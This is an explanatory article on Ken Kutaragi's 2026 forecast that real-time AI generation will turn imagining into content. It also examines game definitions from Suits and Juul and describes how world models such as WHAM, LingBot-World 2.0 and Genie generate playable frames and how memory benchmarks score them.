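# Ken Kutaragi's prediction that AI daydreams will replace video games

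## What Kutaragi said and how it was reported

In interviews published in October 2026, Ken Kutaragi, who led the creation of Sony's PlayStation, predicted that artificial intelligence will generate video and music at the speed of a game console by about 2028 or 2029. He said all content will change when that happens, because imagining something will itself become content. He also thought the market for games might grow about a hundredfold, at which point people would stop calling the product a game. His forecast is about generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, pictures, video or sound and produces new material of the same kind on request.

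Kutaragi led the development of the first three PlayStation consoles and retired from Sony in 2007. He has since run two AI companies, as Dustin Bailey pointed out in GamesRadar+'s *PlayStation creator turned AI CEO Ken Kutaragi predicts AI daydreams will replace video games* (2026), so he has a business interest in the future he describes. The phrase "AI daydreams" comes from that headline. Kutaragi made his remarks at a university panel and in several interviews, and the English-language reports differ on where he spoke and which words he used.

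### The CEREC opening

On 29 September 2026, the University of Electro-Communications in Chofu, western Tokyo, held an opening ceremony for its games research centre, the Creative Entertainment Research and Education Center (CEREC). Kutaragi studied at the university and is now a special visiting professor there. As anymo (2026) reported in *“PlayStationの父”久夛良木健氏が登壇* ("The 'father of PlayStation', Ken Kutaragi, takes the stage"), the university founded the centre in January to bring together research in fields such as AI, virtual reality and robotics, turn the results into games and other entertainment, and train students for that work.

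In *久夛良木健氏が語る、AI時代に求められる人間* ("Ken Kutaragi on the kind of people the AI age needs"), the GameBusiness.jp reporter Takamura (高村, 2026) described a staff that includes specialists in touch and neuroscience, as well as Kenji Matsubara, a former president of Koei Tecmo Holdings and Sega Games. Seven companies take part, including CyberAgent and DeNA, and students had already made games at two events in August. Kutaragi was speaking to students and to people who might hire them, and much of what he said was encouragement.

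Kutaragi shared the stage with the university's president, Masakazu Muramatsu, and spent much of the time discussing how the PlayStation came about. A video game appears on screen as a series of still images, called frames. The frame rate, the number of frames shown each second, is usually 30 or 60 on current consoles. At 60, the console has about 17 milliseconds to produce each frame, and it can't prepare frames ahead of time as a film studio does, because nobody knows what the player will do next. The game engine, the software that runs the game, stores the game state, which is the facts that hold at a given moment, such as where each character stands, the score and what the player is carrying. When the player presses a button, the engine applies the rules, changes the state and draws a new frame from it.

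Kutaragi recalled that around 1990, doing this in three dimensions took a Silicon Graphics workstation costing tens of millions of yen, and people thought such graphics were unlikely to reach the home. The arcade version of the racing game *Ridge Racer* needed three circuit boards, each 30 to 40 centimetres across, with about 200 chips in all. Sony got the game running on a console that sold for 39,800 yen, which Kutaragi called a victory of algorithms. According to 高村, he stressed that the machine had to respond to the player's input in real time as well as show 3D pictures. Given that history, it is natural for him to judge AI by the speed of a console, which involves responsiveness as much as pictures.

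Amber V's *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi says modern games are at a turning point* (2026) summarised the Japanese coverage of the panel for Automaton West, the English sister of a Japanese games site. Kutaragi put the software market at $186 billion and denied that the industry had reached its limits. But he complained that games had grown larger and better-looking while their content stagnated, and that developers still created it much as his own team had on the first PlayStation. He still expected a breakthrough, and told the students that the moment they lost their curiosity it would be "all over". The first reports kept to these themes. At the Japanese site 4Gamer, 大陸新秩序's *PSの生みの親・久夛良木 健氏が「好奇心」の重要性を説いた* ("PlayStation's creator Ken Kutaragi on the importance of 'curiosity'", 2026) led with the advice to students, while GamesRadar+ put the complaint about content in its title, *PlayStation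 creator says games have stagnated* (2026).

Kutaragi talked about AI that day with more reserve than the later headlines suggest. He said that many people find current AI amazing, but that it is still something like a "newborn baby". It answers at once, he said, but every answer is based on information accumulated in the past. Đorđe P (2026), in *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi suggests the video game industry hasn't caught up*, took the comparison from a report by the site GameWatch, which Amber V had also used for the panel.

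Kutaragi concludes that people have to raise the newborn AI. In his view, using AI to extend existing frameworks would not be enough, and demand would be for people who can grow alongside it and make something new. *“PSの父”久夛良木健氏が見据える「次の世界」* ("The 'next world' that Ken Kutaragi, 'father of the PS', has in view"; 高村, 2026), GameBusiness.jp's interview with him, opens with a similar summary of the talk, according to which people should teach and train AI rather than accept its output as is, and Kutaragi called those who can do this "superhumans". On this view, a faster generator would not bring about the future he describes unless people had also raised it well.

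### The two October interviews

GameBusiness.jp spoke to Kutaragi one to one after his talk and ran the interview on 8 October. 高村 asked what Kutaragi, now 76, would do if he were working in games today. He answered that he would use AI to the full, as a partner that evolves with its user and does the work of a hundred people. As an example from outside games, he cited the short serial dramas that producers in the Chinese province of Zhejiang make with AI, including the characters and backgrounds. The producers release various storylines, see which of them leaves viewers wanting the next episode, and repeat the process. Kutaragi said this material is not yet generated in real time, but he expected that to change in another two years. After that, he said, a team of 10 or 20 would eventually be able to make an AAA game, the industry's term for a title with a very large budget and team. When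 高村 agreed that this could well happen, Kutaragi replied that it was more than a possibility and that things would go that way.

Two years from the end of September 2026 is the autumn of 2028, which fits the date Kutaragi gave 4Gamer. This statement is firmer than the one in 4Gamer because he offers it as his own view. The trade site Media Innovation republished the interview on 11 October as 高村 (2026), *「プレイステーションの父」久夛良木健氏が見据える「次の世界」*, with a three-point summary at the top. In the summary, small teams will be able to make AAA games *if* real-time generation becomes possible within two years. Kutaragi's printed answer is less guarded, since he expects that change and reasons from it.

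The sentences about imagination come from 4Gamer. Kutaragi made the forecast there as part of a complaint about what became of the PlayStation. He said that the early console used nearly every advanced technology available, but that after he retired, people from the PC games business moved in and the platform became hardly different from a PC. *索尼 PlayStation 之父久多良木健：现在的 PS 主机正在失去技术创新，已经快变得和 PC 一样了* (2026) ("PlayStation is losing its technical innovation and has almost become a PC"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that he was not writing off consoles, since he granted that a merged market gives developers more customers.

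He objected that progress had moved from games to AI. Nvidia and AMD, two chip makers that once worked with Sony on the PlayStation, have turned to AI, while the games industry has hardly touched it. In Đorđe P's version, he told 4Gamer that despite all the time and money that go into games, the only changes are things like "slightly better shaders" (programs that work out how light and colour fall on a surface) and characters that can speak a bit more. He contrasted this with the early days of 3D fighting games such as *Virtua Fighter* and *Battle Arena Toshinden*, when the technology moved quickly, as he thinks AI does now.

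### Panel or interview

GamesRadar+ ran its "daydreams" article on 9 October, and Automaton followed on 15 October. Bailey wrote in GamesRadar+ that Kutaragi had made the remarks to 4Gamer at "a recent university panel", but Đorđe P wrote in Automaton that he had made them in a follow-up interview with 4Gamer.

The remarks more likely came from the interview than from the panel. Amber V's summary of the panel, which drew on 4Gamer's own report of the ceremony, doesn't mention 2028, thousands of trillions of yen or imagination, and it would be strange for a journalist to omit the speaker's most quotable remarks. The 4Gamer page that Đorđe P links to has the date 6 October in its address, six days after 4Gamer's report of the ceremony. IT之家 also describes the source as an interview. Bailey got the remarks second-hand from a site called Power Up Gaming, and his phrasing has Kutaragi speaking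 both on a panel and to one publication, which is awkward because a panellist addresses a room.

It is a small slip. GameBusiness.jp interviewed Kutaragi after his talk, and if 4Gamer did the same, the talk and the interview were perhaps an hour apart. But readers of the GamesRadar+ version could easily think Kutaragi had presented a thesis about the end of games to an academic audience, when he seems to have been answering a reporter's questions.

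He returned to the subject later in the autumn, apparently in an interview with the trade publication The Game Business. GamesRadar+'s *PlayStation creator says "the age may be coming where we don't need any consoles"* (2026) gave high prices and AI as his reasons and quoted him as saying "It's not a healthy situation". Multiplayer.it's *Il creatore di PlayStation teme il futuro delle console* (2026) ("The creator of PlayStation fears for the future of consoles") gave the same two reasons. He sounds more worried in these reports than he did in October.

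### Imagination, delusions, daydreams

The two English versions of the 4Gamer remarks part company at exactly the point that gave the story its headline.

| | GamesRadar+, 9 October | Đorđe P, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "at the same speed as today's game consoles" | "at the same speed as today's consoles" |
| What becomes content | "Communication and imagination will become content" | "Communication and delusions will become content" |
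| The activity itself | "Imagining things will become content itself" | "Fantasizing itself will become a type of content" |
| Market | from over 30 trillion yen to around 3,000 trillion | the same figures |
| Name | "it won't even be called a game anymore" | no equivalent |

Bailey said that his text came from DeepL, a machine translator, and warned that it might have lost some nuance. Đorđe P's article has no note on translation. The two texts are otherwise so similar, including the phrase "sometime around 2028 to 2029", that they may well come from similar machine output. If so, somebody at Automaton checked the Japanese and rejected the word "imagination".

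The Japanese word is very likely *mōsō* (妄想), though this is an inference from the translations, since neither English article prints the original. A Japanese speaker who meant imagination in the ordinary, approving sense would normally say *sōzō* (想像), which a translator would be unlikely to render as "delusions". Psychiatrists use *mōsō* for a patient's delusions, but in everyday talk it means an enjoyable and slightly embarrassing daydream. The verb, *mōsō suru*, is close to "fantasize". The word also appears in the GameBusiness.jp interview, in a heading that translates roughly as "Toward an age when *mōsō* can come true". The editors wrote that heading, so it doesn't prove anything about what Kutaragi told 4Gamer, but it does show that journalists chose the word after listening to him.

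"Delusions" is then too clinical and "imagination" too respectable. The best English word may be "daydreams", which Bailey used in the headline even though the translation Bailey was working from had "imagination". Bailey also chose the word "replace". In the quotations, Kutaragi says that AI will "transform games into entertainment" and that all content will change. Bailey took this to mean that Kutaragi is convinced daydreams will soon replace video games, which is understandable given the remark about the name. But in the interview that GameBusiness.jp had published the day before, Kutaragi explained how small teams would come to make big-budget games, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that games are about to disappear.

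### Four claims in one forecast

Without the headline, Kutaragi's prediction comes down to four claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One of his claims is that by about 2028 or 2029, AI will generate video and music in real time, as fast as today's consoles produce their output. Both English versions use the words "It's predicted that" without naming a forecaster, company or study. Kutaragi mentions research going on "behind the scenes" but gives no details. He may know of unpublished work, or he may be repeating what people in his business generally expect. He also doesn't specify a frame rate or level of picture quality, or say whether the AI would run on a home machine or in a data centre. Without these details, the claim is easier to satisfy than it sounds. A system that generated 60 frames a second but ignored the person watching would literally match a console's speed, but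 it wouldn't meet the standard Kutaragi himself applied to the first PlayStation, which had to respond to the player.

He also claims that once generation is fast enough, communication and *mōsō* will themselves become a new kind of content. That may not happen even if the hardware arrives on time, because audiences might still prefer worlds that somebody else has made for them.

Kutaragi says the market might grow from over 30 trillion yen to around 3,000 trillion. This is by far the boldest number in the interview and the least supported, as neither English version includes a year or a calculation for it.

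Kutaragi's last claim is that people will stop using the word "game" for the result. In the GamesRadar+ version, this remark comes straight after the market figure and begins "If that happens", so he ties the loss of the name to a market of 3,000 trillion yen. Bailey's headline instead links the disappearance of games to the daydreams. Someone could accept Kutaragi's date for real-time generation, and even his idea that daydreams will become content, and still expect people in 2029 to say they are playing a game.

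## What it means for imagining to become content

Read as literally as the quotations allow, Kutaragi's forecast describes a medium in which a person imagines something and conveys it to an AI system, which turns it into moving pictures and sound that keep responding to that person. The system would do this within milliseconds, as a console does, with no wait for a finished clip. His sentence about real-time generation mentions only speed, so the continued response is an inference from the standard he applied to the first PlayStation.

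None of the reports has Kutaragi explaining how the system would learn what the user is imagining. "Imagining things will become content itself" could describe a machine that reads thoughts, but he doesn't mention one, and the simpler assumption is that the user speaks, types or presses buttons. Someone who daydreams about a temple has usually not decided how many columns it has, but a picture has to show a specific number, so the system must choose one. It would settle far more of these details than the user specifies, which would make the result joint work even if the user felt like its only author. Kutaragi seems comfortable with this. He calls AI a partner, and in Đorđe P's account he expects "us humans and the AI" to shape the future.

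It is less clear whose imagination he means. The heading about *mōsō* in the GameBusiness.jp interview introduces a passage on how teams make games, so the daydreamer there is a developer with ten or twenty colleagues. Kutaragi also told 高村 that the Chinese AI dramas give viewers less of an interactive response than a game does, but that their makers go back and forth with the AI as they produce an episode. With fast enough generation, viewers could do this themselves. But his remarks also fit a system in which software takes over the makers' routine of trying out storylines and keeping whichever one leaves people wanting more, and runs it for a single viewer from minute to minute. The system would then be directing, using the viewer's fantasy as material for something tuned to hold attention.

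Kutaragi doesn't say whether the daydreams would have rules or anything to win, or whether events could go against the user. He lists "communication" alongside *mōsō*, which suggests that he expects other people to take part, although he could also mean conversation with the AI.

### Daydreams, films and sandbox games

People can already spend time in imagined worlds in several ways. In chatbot role-play, a user acts out a story with a language model, an AI system that writes text. A sandbox game gives players a world and tools and lets them choose what to do with them.

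| | Who controls events | Does the world resist the user's wishes? | Can anyone else enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private daydream | The daydreamer | Hardly at all | No |
| Dream | Usually nobody, at least on purpose | Often | No |
| Film | The film-makers, in advance | Completely | Others can watch but not act |
| Chatbot role-play | The user and the model, in turns | A little, but the user can usually insist | Usually not |
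| Sandbox game | The player, within the makers' rules | Yes, wherever the rules apply | Often |
| Kutaragi's medium | The user and the AI, in unknown shares | He doesn't say | Perhaps |

A private daydream is closest to what the word *mōsō* suggests, but it isn't commercial content, because the daydreamer can't hand it over to anyone else. Once a system has put the fantasy on a screen, the user can record it, show it to friends or sell it. It can also surprise the user. The people and events in a dream seem to come from outside, although the sleeper's own mind supplies them, and a generated world would also contain much that the user never asked for. Unlike most sleepers, the user could correct it or switch it off.

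The main difference between a film and an AI-generated daydream is that the film is finished. Everyone who has seen a film has seen the same one and can argue about it afterwards, but two people who had each generated their own daydream could only describe them to each other.

Chatbot role-play is the closest existing thing to what Kutaragi describes. It offers a made-up world that responds to whatever the user says, mostly in words, so the user has to picture the faces and rooms. Kutaragi's medium would generate the pictures and sound, so people would do less of that imagining than they do now.

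A sandbox game gives players nearly as much freedom as a generated world, but its makers decide in advance how stone, water and fire behave, and the rules are the same for every player. In a generated world, stone could behave however the user described, unless something fixed its behaviour. The user is playing a game only if something does fix it.

### Two definitions of a game

In *The Elements of Sport*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) defines game-playing by four elements. The first is a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, "game", and distinguishes it from winning, because a runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first and still not have won. The second is the means that the rules permit. The third is the rules themselves, which forbid the most efficient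 ways of reaching the goal, such as a boxer shooting his opponent to put him down for a count of ten. The fourth is the players' attitude of accepting the rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. Suits also gives a shorter version, which he admits is only approximate, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The definition has to include the attitude because people reject efficient means for many reasons. Cutting off one's head would cure a toothache, but people don't do it because it would kill them. Runners stay off the infield even though crossing it would be safe. Suits illustrates the difference with two travellers going from A to C under a rule that bars the fastest route, through B. Smith is going to hear a concert and resents the rule. Jones supports it because he is in a race, and wants to reach C without going through B and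 before Robinson does.

Suits (1967) had himself raised a serious objection to this line of thought in *What Is a Game?*. A golfer aims to get a ball into a hole with a club in as few strokes as possible, not by any means available, and a club is the most efficient tool for that purpose. Described this way, golf involves no sacrifice of efficiency, and the golfer looks like anyone else trying to do a job well. The 1973 definition avoids this objection by measuring efficiency against the prelusory goal, which is simply that the ball is in the hole, and the golfer has agreed to use a club even though it is a terrible tool for achieving that.

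This answer works as long as one can describe the goal apart from the game. That is easy in golf, where the goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone could do by hand. It is harder in a video game, where the princess to be rescued exists only in the software. The definition still fits, though less naturally, if the goal is to make the closing scene appear on the screen and the player declines the efficient means of looking it up online.

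Jesper Juul (2003), in *The Game, the Player, the World*, compared seven earlier definitions, Suits's among them, and arrived at a list of six features:

1. Fixed rules.
2. An outcome that can vary and that nobody can dispute, such as a score.
3. Some outcomes that count as better than others.
4. Effort by the player to influence the outcome.
5. A player who cares about the outcome, and is happy to win and unhappy to lose.
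6. Real-life consequences that are optional, so that people can play the same game for money or for nothing.

The cases that Juul says fall short of being games are more useful here than his list of features. He considers *SimCity*, in which the player builds and runs a city, borderline because it sets no explicit goal. Tabletop role-playing games are also borderline, because a human referee runs them and the rules are always open to discussion. Free-form play, which has no rules, is not a game, and neither is watching a film. Traffic has most of the features, but it is not a game either, because nobody can opt out of the consequences of a crash.

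The best objection to the list comes from Juul himself. *The Game, the Player, the World at 20 Years* (Juul, 2023) observes that outcomes feel less central than they did in 2003, now that so many games keep a player's statistics running indefinitely. It also finds widespread agreement that an open-ended simulation can be a game without telling the player what is good or bad, and that "walking simulators" can be games too, even though they can deliver a more or less fixed experience over which the player has very little control. This is a large concession, because in 2003 Juul had called the six features necessary and sufficient. He replies that he was describing a classic model, and that the 2003 paper already showed video games moving away from it. That is a fair defence, but it means the list can be used to measure how far something differs from a classic game like chess, not to settle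 what people will call it.

### Three worlds without a fixed goal

*Minecraft* is a game about digging up and placing blocks. In survival mode, players must gather materials and fend off monsters. In creative mode, they have unlimited blocks, can fly and are safe from harm. Someone building a cathedral in creative mode may spend months on it, but they generally use the quickest method available. Under Suits's definition, they are making something rather than playing a game, unless they take on a restriction for its own sake, such as finishing within an hour. On Juul's 2003 list, creative mode belongs with *SimCity*. It has firm rules about what blocks do and it takes effort, but it has no winning outcome.

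*AI Dungeon*, a text adventure that Nick Walton released in 2019, is closer to what Kutaragi describes. The player types any action, and a language model writes what happens next. It resembles a tabletop role-playing game with a program as referee, so Juul's reason for calling tabletop games borderline applies even more strongly. A human referee who bends a rule usually remembers doing so, and players can hold the referee to it. A language model may contradict itself, for example by having a locked door open on the next page. Juul adds that flexible rules account for much of the fun in role-playing games, so this looseness is not simply a defect. For Suits, the difficulty is that a player can type that the dragon falls dead, or edit the story until it does. It is still a game for players who refrain from this, but players who do it freely are writing fiction with the model's help.

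In the third case, someone walks through a generated city with no prelusory goal and no obstacle, so Suits would not count it as a game. It also lacks several of the features in Juul's definition. No outcome is better than another, the walker need not care how the walk ends, and moving about takes little effort. It has more in common with watching a fireplace, which Juul does not count as a game, than with chess. But it also closely resembles a walking simulator, which Juul now accepts as a game. The two definitions give different results here because Suits is describing an activity, whereas Juul is trying to keep up with how people use the word "game".

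### A world where every wish works

Suppose the generator does whatever the user says. The user is standing at the edge of a gorge and wants to get into a castle on the far side, which has a dragon at the gate. They could climb down and up again, then fight or trick the dragon. They could also say "I'm in the castle", and the next frame would show the great hall, with no effort and no chance of failure.

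In Suits's terms, the prelusory goal is for the user's view to show the inside of the castle. Wishing is the most efficient way to reach that goal, as it would be for any other goal in such a world, and no rule forbids it. Suits says that "if no means whatever are ruled out, then the game ceases to exist". The gorge and the dragon are still on the screen, but they have become scenery, because they block the way only as long as the user lets them. A user who climbs down anyway because they want the climb isn't playing a game either, since they are getting what they want in the most direct way.

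A world in which the user always gets their way also lacks Juul's features of a game, because the outcome no longer varies in any way that matters and takes no effort to bring about. Juul gives the example of noughts and crosses, which stops working as a contest when both players have understood it and draw every time. He remarks that people would probably not play a game much if reaching the goal were easier than missing it. Julian Togelius, who researches games and AI, made a related point about generated worlds in NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could reinvent what it means to play*: "The more content you generate, the more boring it might be."

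But the user can bring the game back by resolving to reach the castle without wishing. This is Jones's goal, with wishing in place of B. The gorge is an obstacle again, and an unnecessary one, because the user could still remove it by speaking. If they give in halfway across and wish themselves into the hall, then on Suits's account they have stopped playing rather than won by cheating, like a golfer who kicks the ball into the cup. This is true even if nobody enforces the rule, just as it is for a golfer playing alone.

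The reason for accepting the rule does matter. Suppose the company behind the generator charged for each wish, and the user climbed the gorge to save money. The user would face the same rocks under the same restriction but, like Smith, would be putting up with a slow route for reasons unrelated to play. If the company instead allowed three wishes per quest to make quests more exciting, and users accepted the limit for that reason, the company would have designed a game.

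A rule against wishing is harder to state than a rule against carrying a golf ball, because in this medium users do everything by expressing it. "I jump the gorge" is an action, and "I land safely on the other side" is a wish. A workable rule would let users say what they attempt and leave the result to something that can make the attempt fail. If the system lets every attempt succeed because it has learned to please, users can follow the rule perfectly and still never meet an obstacle. There is also no game if every attempt must fail, as in Suits's example of a race whose runners must stay on the track while the finish line lies somewhere off it. The gorge must also stay the same width from one attempt to the next, or users can't get better at jumping it. So the game requires both self-restraint from users and a system that can keep the world consistent.

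Other people change the case, because their wishes can conflict. In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from his book *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes two retired officers, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan moves his queen illegally to give check, and Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Each answers the other's move with another violation, and they end up fighting through the night. Two users with unlimited wishes in one generated world would have the same kind of conflict. One could call up a dragon, and the other could delete it. They couldn't settle the matter by fighting unless the system allowed it, so somebody would have to decide whose wish prevails, and that decision would be a rule. A world where every wish is granted can therefore have only one user, or several who never disagree. If Kutaragi's "communication" means that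 people will share their fantasies, they will meet some resistance from each other's wishes.

Suits's general answer to why anyone would give up wishing is that games let people exercise abilities that ordinary life has no use for, such as a good golf swing. He allows that games of pure chance need no skill, and says they produce hope and fear instead. A generator that surprised its user could produce hope and fear without setting any challenge. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a Utopia whose inhabitants have everything they want without effort, and he argues that playing games is what they would have left to do. Research Outreach (2020) describes the work of the philosopher Deborah Vossen, who accordingly gives the Utopians the task of devising magnificent games. If Suits is right about Utopia, a machine that granted every wish would give people more reason to play games than they have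 today.

### What "it won't even be called a game" could mean

The remark might predict only a change of name. Whether people call something a game depends a good deal on status. Juul recalls that in the 1990s writers of hypertext fiction, stories that readers explore by following links, didn't want their works called games because they hoped to be taken seriously. Some later works made with a tool called Twine look much the same on the surface, and Juul insists that they are games. Will Wright, who designed *SimCity*, said it was a toy, but people went on calling it a game. A company selling generated fantasies to adults who don't think of themselves as gamers might well avoid the word "game", even if its customers were playing one.

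He might also mean that games will become part of a wider category. This fits his words best, since in GamesRadar+'s version he ties the loss of the name to the hundredfold growth of the market. A market of that size would have to include many things that nobody now calls games, such as films, conversation and idle fantasy, and "game" would be a strange name for all of them. But the word's recent history counts against his prediction, because its meaning has been expanding to cover new things rather than giving way to other words. Juul wrote in 2023 that "video game" can stand for "any audiovisual experience with player input", which describes Kutaragi's medium rather well.

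On the strongest reading, the prediction means that people will be doing something different, and the wishing case gives that claim some content. On Suits's account, a person who wishes their way from scene to scene isn't playing, even if the pictures look exactly like those of a fantasy game. Mitchell, writing in the journal *Game Studies*, cautions against treating Suits's definitions as universal truths and prefers to read them in their social context, so his account wouldn't oblige anyone to change how they talk. The difference would still be real, and neither the speed of the generator nor the size of the market could settle whether people were wishing or playing. The same person could wish with the software one day and play with it the next by agreeing to cross the gorge on foot.

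## How AI generates a playable world in real time

A game engine stores the width of the gorge in front of the castle as a number, so the gorge stays the same width from one jump to the next. The systems closest to the medium Kutaragi describes are world models, which are AI models that predict what happens next in an environment from what has happened so far and what the user does. Most of them keep no record of the gorge's width.

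### Storing a world and predicting one

When a player turns left in a castle courtyard, a conventional engine uses the stored shapes of the walls to work out which ones are now in view, then draws them. The engine can then discard the picture, because the game state holds everything it needs to draw the next one.

A world model has no courtyard to look up. It takes the recent pictures and the command to turn left, and generates a picture that would plausibly follow, on the pattern of the many training videos in which a camera swings to the left. Researchers write this as a probability:

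*p*(next frame | past frames, actions)

The vertical bar means "given". The past frames are the images shown so far, or as many of them as fit in the model's context window, which is the limit on how much it can take in at once. The actions are the player's inputs up to and including the current one. The *p* stands for probability. The model makes some next frames more probable than others, rather than calculating a single correct picture, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called LingBot-World 2.0, multiplies these terms, one for each frame, to get the probability of a whole session. Every frame the model generates becomes one of the past frames from which it generates the next.

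The formula has no term for the game state. The next frame can reflect that a castle gate is locked only if an earlier frame shows the lock or gates in the training videos were usually locked. When the player opens a door for the first time, the past frames don't determine what is behind it. In a conventional game, a designer has already made the room. A world model generates it as the door opens, and its only record of the room afterward is the frames that showed it.

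### From a key press to a picture

Each step of play starts with the player's input. LingBot-World 2.0 turns the press of a movement key into a new camera position and angle, and also accepts written instructions, such as a request for snow. Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM) imitates the multiplayer game *Bleeding Edge*. Its software turns controller button presses and stick movements into tokens, small units like the pieces of words that a language model processes.

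Full pictures contain too much data to predict directly, so a separate neural network called an encoder compresses them. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compresses four frames of 864 × 480 pixels into a grid of 405 patches.

LingBot-World 2.0 and Matrix-Game 4.0 then use diffusion to predict the next compressed frame. The software starts with random noise in place of that frame. The network uses the earlier frames and the player's input to estimate how to change the noise into a plausible picture. The software makes part of that change and runs the network again to get a new estimate, repeating these steps until the frame is clean.

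WHAM predicts tokens instead. Its encoder represents each frame as 540 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual fragments, and the model predicts them one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. That takes hundreds of passes through a large network for every frame, and WHAM needs minutes to produce a few frames. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) presents WHAM-RT, a version that is about 79 times faster, with a modest loss of quality. A large network drafts all the tokens of the next frame at once. The software then blanks out a random 55% of them, and a network half the size fills the gaps using the tokens that remain. WHAM-RT can repeat this several times, blanking out fewer tokens each time. It reaches 17 frames a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

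Finally, a decoder turns the compressed frame back into pixels, the screen shows it, and the frame joins the context for the next step.

A high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick response. Matrix-Game 4.0 can generate 83 frames a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. But its latency, the delay between a key press and the first frame that reflects it, is 112 milliseconds. The system generates frames in chunks of four, and each key press has to pass through every stage before the screen changes.

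### Learning from recorded play

To learn how pictures change with the player's actions, a model needs examples of both. Microsoft's studio Ninja Theory, which made *Bleeding Edge*, had about 500,000 recorded sessions, collected with the players' consent. Each recording pairs the video with the controller signals, synchronized by a timecode. For WHAM-RT, Stevenson and colleagues used about a year of play from a single map.

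Microsoft's researchers then trained a model on only 28 hours of play. Players crowd around the starting points and the corridors leading out of them, so a random sample would mostly repeat those places. The researchers divided the map into a three-dimensional grid, picked 1,000 moments spread evenly across it, and kept the 100 seconds of play that followed each one. The resulting model was more stable over long runs than the one trained on the full year, although it had to learn only one character instead of 13. Stevenson and colleagues hope this will let small creative teams train their own models. It might, but such a team would have to plan its 28 hours of recording carefully, because it wouldn't have a year of play to choose from as Microsoft's researchers did. The researchers also reused an image encoder trained on the full collection.

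Most video on the internet has no record of which buttons were pressed. Google DeepMind's first Genie model, in 2024, learned its own set of actions from such video. During training, one network compares the earlier frames with the next one and represents the change as one of a handful of codes. A second network tries to reproduce the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. Because a single code can't describe a whole picture, the two networks do best when it captures the kind of change, such as the character moving right or jumping. For play, the developers remove the first network and let the player supply the codes by pressing buttons. The codes aren't labeled during training, so people learn what each one does by trying it.

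To train LingBot-World 2.0, Gao and colleagues combined first-person videos of people handling objects, footage from games and the Unreal game engine, and a lot of web video. The game footage comes with exact signals for actions such as attacking or flying, which are hard to recover from ordinary video. For the rest, an AI model that interprets images wrote a caption for each short stretch, so that LingBot-World 2.0 could learn to respond to instructions that change during play.

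### Cutting the number of steps

A diffusion model may need dozens of noise-removal steps for each chunk of video, which is far too slow for play. Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a second model, the student, to produce in a few steps what the original, the teacher, produces in many. *AlayaWorld* (2026) describes a model that needs four steps after distillation, down from about 30, and generates video at 24 frames a second.

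Gao and colleagues distilled LingBot-World 2.0 in two stages. The first stage uses the path that the teacher model follows from noise to a picture. Every point on that path leads to the same picture, so they trained the student model to produce the same output from any point, which lets it cover most of the path in one step. Pictures made in so few steps tend to lose quality, so the second stage improves them using two networks. One estimates what would make the student's output look more like real video, the other estimates what is typical of the student's own output, and training adjusts the student according to the difference. The researchers did this on long runs in which the student continued from its own frames, because during play it will have only those imperfect frames to work from and must be able to recover from their errors.

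Matrix-Game 4.0 shows how much of the speed comes from distillation and how much from ordinary engineering. Zhang and colleagues started from a version that already needed only four steps and ran at 4.5 frames a second, with a delay of more than a second. Going from four steps to one roughly doubled the speed. A smaller decoder, less precise arithmetic and better use of the graphics card brought the total gain to about 19 times, or 83 frames a second. With two steps, the setting they used to demonstrate picture quality, the model generates 57 frames a second.

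### Leaving a room and coming back

Suppose a player leaves a study with a desk, an armchair and one window, spends a minute in the corridor and goes back in. Two things may have gone wrong. The picture may have deteriorated, so that the wallpaper is smeared and the desk has begun to bend. This is drift, the build-up of small errors as the model generates each frame from its own earlier output. Or the picture may be sharp but show a different study, with a sofa instead of the armchair and a second window. This happens because the frames that showed the first study have dropped out of the context window, so the model generates a new one.

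Gao and colleagues ran LingBot-World 2.0 for over an hour and saw no loss of picture quality. This is a strong result against drift, but it rests on one session that they judged by eye. Memory remains a separate problem, as they concede that a place the player revisits "tends to be regenerated rather than recalled".

Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SceneMemBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave eight models a starting image and a series of movements that turned the camera away and brought the same scene back into view, either from the original position or from a new one. An AI judge then compared the first picture with the one after the return, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for five of the models:

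| Model | Same scene, original view | Same layout, original view | Same scene, new view | Same layout, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 scored best, but even it sometimes returned to a different scene altogether. Its layout score was only 0.52 when the scene was viewed from a new position, which is how a player usually sees a room the second time. The system that ran for an hour without visible decay scored very badly. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, so one Google model was scoring another. People who checked its preferences broadly agreed with them, though less so for some of the new views. The test also checks only that the camera moved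 in a recognisable way, not that it completed the turn, so some scores may be too high or too low.

Turning away from a scene and back only once is also an easy test. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having the camera turn away and back three times. Between the first return and the third, the average score for objects' appearance fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for people's identity fell by 0.22. Part of the decline occurred because the camera missed its original angle by more each time. But scores for whole scenes also fell in the cases where the camera had demonstrably left and returned.

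A room should sometimes change while the player is out, as when a candle burns down. HY-WorldPlay was the best of the nine models at keeping people, objects and scenery the same, but it started only 31.7% of the events the test called for. The first LingBot-World was much weaker at keeping things the same but had the highest overall score for events, 0.81. The scoring exaggerates the gap because an event that never starts gets zero on every question about how it continued. Several LingBot developers also helped create the test. Still, a model can score well on consistency if very little happens in its world, and that would make a dull game.

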